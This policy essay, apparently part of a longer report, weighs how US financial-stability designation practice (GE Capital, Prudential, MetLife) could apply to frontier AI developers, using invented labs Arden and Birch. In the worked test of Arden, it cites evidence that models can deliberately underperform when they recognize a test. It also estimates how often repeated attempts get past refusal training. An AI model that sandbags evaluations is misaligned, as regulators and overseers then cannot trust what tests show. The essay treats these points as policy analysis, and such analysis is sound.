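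The figure also comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can check. When AI models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

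The pace could also change. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. But long extrapolations quickly become absurd. The same arithmetic gives 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase, over the six years that Janet Yellen said a designation could take under the 2019 guidance.

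Even a much slower trend would leave a regulator voting on old evidence. Mehta proposes setting review periods in weeks or a few quarters. A regulator could also designate the company instead of the model, refresh the test results just before the vote, and let basic duties apply while the company contests its designation, as the EU does. A wrongly designated developer would then have to meet those duties before anyone had heard its case. That is tolerable for reporting duties, but an order to withhold a model for months could make a developer lose its lead, so such an order should expire quickly unless the regulator proves its case.

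### Earning release or waiting for an election

The Council released GE Capital after the company had halved its assets, and Prudential after it had grown by 17 percent and the Council's membership had changed. An AI developer could reasonably conclude from these cases that waiting for the Council's membership to change is easier than changing its own business.

A regulator could weaken that incentive by stating, when it designates a developer, what changes would end the designation. If it later released the developer without those changes, it would have to admit that it had changed its mind and explain why. This would make the reversal visible and give a court something to review. A new administration could still reverse its predecessor's designations, and it should be able to, because some designations are mistakes.

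Release from designation is also harder for an AI developer to earn than for a lender. GE Capital could sell its loans and no longer owe the money that had funded them. Arden can stop offering a dangerous model, but if it has published the weights, other people still have them. Under a useful provision of the 2026 proposal, a nonbank financial company that acquired most of a designated company's assets or liabilities would itself count as designated. An AI law could similarly extend a developer's duties to whoever acquires its model's weights, though that would not address stolen copies.

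Mehta would tighten requirements when capabilities surge and loosen them when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen may last through elections better than rules that only accumulate. This is politically sensible, but at the current rate of progress developers might wait a long time for the requirements to relax.

### Who decides

The Council's only voting member with insurance expertise opposed both of the designations that companies contested, and the majority outvoted him. MetLife also complained that the same officials had investigated and judged it. An AI regulator could address both concerns by requiring the majority to reply in writing to an expert's dissent and by separating investigators from decision-makers.

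Thomas's design separates them fairly well. Staff of the self-regulatory body would examine developers and try to settle disputes. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to a government supervisor and finally to a federal court. The drawback is that the evidence would age further with each appeal.

His main argument for a private board is independence. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any agency will shift its policies with elections to some extent. The president could not remove the board's members, whose staggered terms would last more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

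But the board would be less independent than this suggests, because the supervisor could veto candidates, approve the budget and impose its own rule if the board responded inadequately to a request. A determined administration could therefore still direct much of the board's work. Thomas would limit these powers by subject and let courts review them, which would help but also bring back litigation.

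Industry funding creates a different problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers that paid credit-rating agencies before 2008. They would bar industry funding for writing safety standards, but would let developers fund shared testing tools if the funding agreements also guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones.

Guaranteed access to information matters at least as much as who sits on the board. The Council could compel financial data and knew which regulators held more. An AI board that saw only what developers chose to show it would make poor decisions, even if Congress had balanced its membership carefully.

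### Entrenchment and implied rescue

If complying with a safety law cost every covered developer $20 million a year, the expense would equal 0.05 percent of Arden's $40 billion in revenue but 40 percent of the $50 million in revenue at Birch, the invented new laboratory. Mehta warns that such costs can protect large companies from competition, and suggests shared compliance tools and lighter requirements for smaller developers.

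Comparing the cost of compliance with revenue exaggerates the problem for frontier developers. Birch spends $1.5 billion a year on research, and compliance would add about 1.3 percent. Thomas also points out that taking part costs little compared with frontier-scale computing. Entrenchment is a stronger objection to a low threshold, which would cover companies that spend far less than Birch.

The evidence is mixed on whether designation leads investors to expect a government rescue. Investors at first seemed to treat the international list of important insurers as a promise of help, but they treated the end of MetLife's designation as a gain. The Council's 2026 proposal assumes that designation makes investors less likely to expect a rescue, and it would count the loss of any implicit "too big to fail" subsidy as a benefit.

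A safety law could reduce the danger by denying designated developers access to public loans and by keeping words like "systemically important" out of the label. Mehta's label, "Systemically Important AI Institution," would increase the danger. A fair objection is that investors care about what a government would do in a crisis, regardless of the label.

But investors could still expect a rescue even if no developer were designated. Leicht points out that OpenAI's deals give other companies and foreign governments a stake in its survival, and doubts that the rest of the industry could easily withstand its failure.

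### Arden under the 2026 test

Suppose Arden's newest model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network in 30 of 100 attempts, and a regulator wants to apply the Council's 2026 test to Arden. The regulator would replace financial distress with dangerous model capability and keep severe damage to the US economy as the threshold. No law currently allows a regulator to do this.

| Step | Evidence about an insurer | Evidence about Arden | What is missing |
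|---|---|---|---|
| Address the activity at all firms first | Industry data from insurance regulators | Hacking tests from every developer | A regulator with authority over what models can do |
| Preliminary review | Accounts and regulatory filings | Arden's published test results | A standard test, so that results are comparable |
| Off-ramp of 180 days | Less securities lending, more cash | Refusal training and restricted access | An agreed point at which the risk is fixed |
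| Likelihood | Leverage, market prices, past failures | Tests of ability and records of misuse | A way to turn test results into a yearly probability |
| Severe damage | Creditors' losses and forced sales | Networks at risk and time to repair them | A map of shared weaknesses, and a figure for "severe" |
| Benefits justify costs | Costs of similar bank rules | Delayed products and security spending | Any record of how much harm supervision prevents |

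The activities-first step would probably end quickly, because no existing regulator can order every developer to limit hacking ability. The regulator would have to ask Congress for a law or move on to Arden.

It would be hard to decide whether Arden has completed the off-ramp, though the off-ramp otherwise looks more promising. Suppose Arden trains the model to refuse hacking requests and the training stops 99 percent of attempts to get around it. If attempts succeed independently of one another, a person who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once, and a person who makes 500 has a 99 percent chance. Whether 99 percent is good enough therefore depends on how many attempts Arden allows before it closes an account, and on whether the person can open another.

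Capability is in one way easier to assess than financial distress, because Arden's model can already do what the regulator fears. But a test that doesn't elicit a capability is much weaker evidence than one that does. The testers may have given poor instructions, and Mehta cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they recognize a test.

Mehta would measure how thorough the testing was by weighting testers' hours for their independence and their access to the model. Suppose, as placeholder weights, that an hour with the public interface counts for 0.2 and an hour with full access to the model's internals counts for 1. A thousand hours by independent testers with the public interface would then count as much as 200 hours by equally independent testers with full access. The total indicates how much confidence a result deserves, not how dangerous the model is.

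The likelihood of severe damage depends on who uses the model, how well companies defend themselves and whether rival models offer the same ability anyway. There are no comparable past cases from which to estimate it. If delays to new models cost $0.5 billion a year, and the $500 billion loss and one-fifth reduction from the earlier cost-benefit example still apply, designation would break even at a 0.5 percent yearly chance of severe damage. The actual chance could be ten times higher or ten times lower, and nobody can tell which.

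The 2026 proposal would let the Council explain such gaps instead of filling them. A regulator could therefore write an equally defensible case for or against designating Arden, depending on which outcome it preferred, so the test would do little to settle the question.

A better test for this kind of danger would start from a model's capabilities, the one thing the regulator can measure. Mehta suggests that controls should tighten immediately when a model crosses a capability threshold announced in advance. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then avoid looking for the capability. This objection is serious if developers run the tests, but weaker if outside examiners run them and every large developer has to admit the examiners.

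### Two readings of the record

The favourable reading is that the Council used its power sparingly and its mistakes were corrected. In the anxious years after the crisis, it applied an intrusive power to only four companies. It released GE Capital after the company made itself safer. A judge overturned the one designation that reached court because the Council had not justified it. Later members re-examined the fear of a mass run by policyholders and found the evidence weak. None of the four companies has failed since its release. Even when the Council did not use the power, having it made milder tools more effective, as when the Council pressed the SEC over money market funds.

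ICI's *Establishing Certainty in Financial Regulations* concludes that designation should be a last resort. Applied to AI, this principle favours strong court review of designations and easy release from them, because early judgments about a new technology will often be wrong.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a policy that fits this reading. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, whereas insurers had no reason to seek designation. But a developer that expected to fail certification could stay out, and the lawsuits it would still face would come only after the harm.

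On the other reading, opponents disabled a power that the country needed. Congress created the power because nobody had been responsible for AIG as a whole. By October 2018 it applied to no company, and the insurers it had covered were released before the Federal Reserve finished any standard for them. Kress (2019) warned the Senate that the Council's proposed procedures would make new designations exceedingly difficult and any designation hard to defend in court.

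Companies also learned that they can win by delaying. MetLife's case took about 32 months from the first notice to the court's ruling, two-thirds of a presidential term. Mehta and Thomas both draw a similar lesson for AI, since both look for arrangements that can outlast an election. The improvised restrictions of June 2026 also support this lesson. The government intervened without a usable formal power, much as it did with AIG in 2008, but with less warning and no settled procedure.

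Ten years without a failure does not show which reading is right, because large insurers fail so rarely that there would probably have been no failures even if the Council had been wrong to release them. GE Capital's case supports the first reading, and Prudential's mostly supports the second.

Whether to designate an AI developer early or wait for better evidence depends largely on whether the government can correct a missed designation later. If the danger is that Arden goes bankrupt or its service fails, regulators could still limit banks' exposure or arrange a replacement, so waiting does relatively little harm. If Arden publishes the weights of a model that helps people make weapons, no later designation can retrieve them. The case for waiting is much weaker in that situation, even though the evidence will be just as incomplete.
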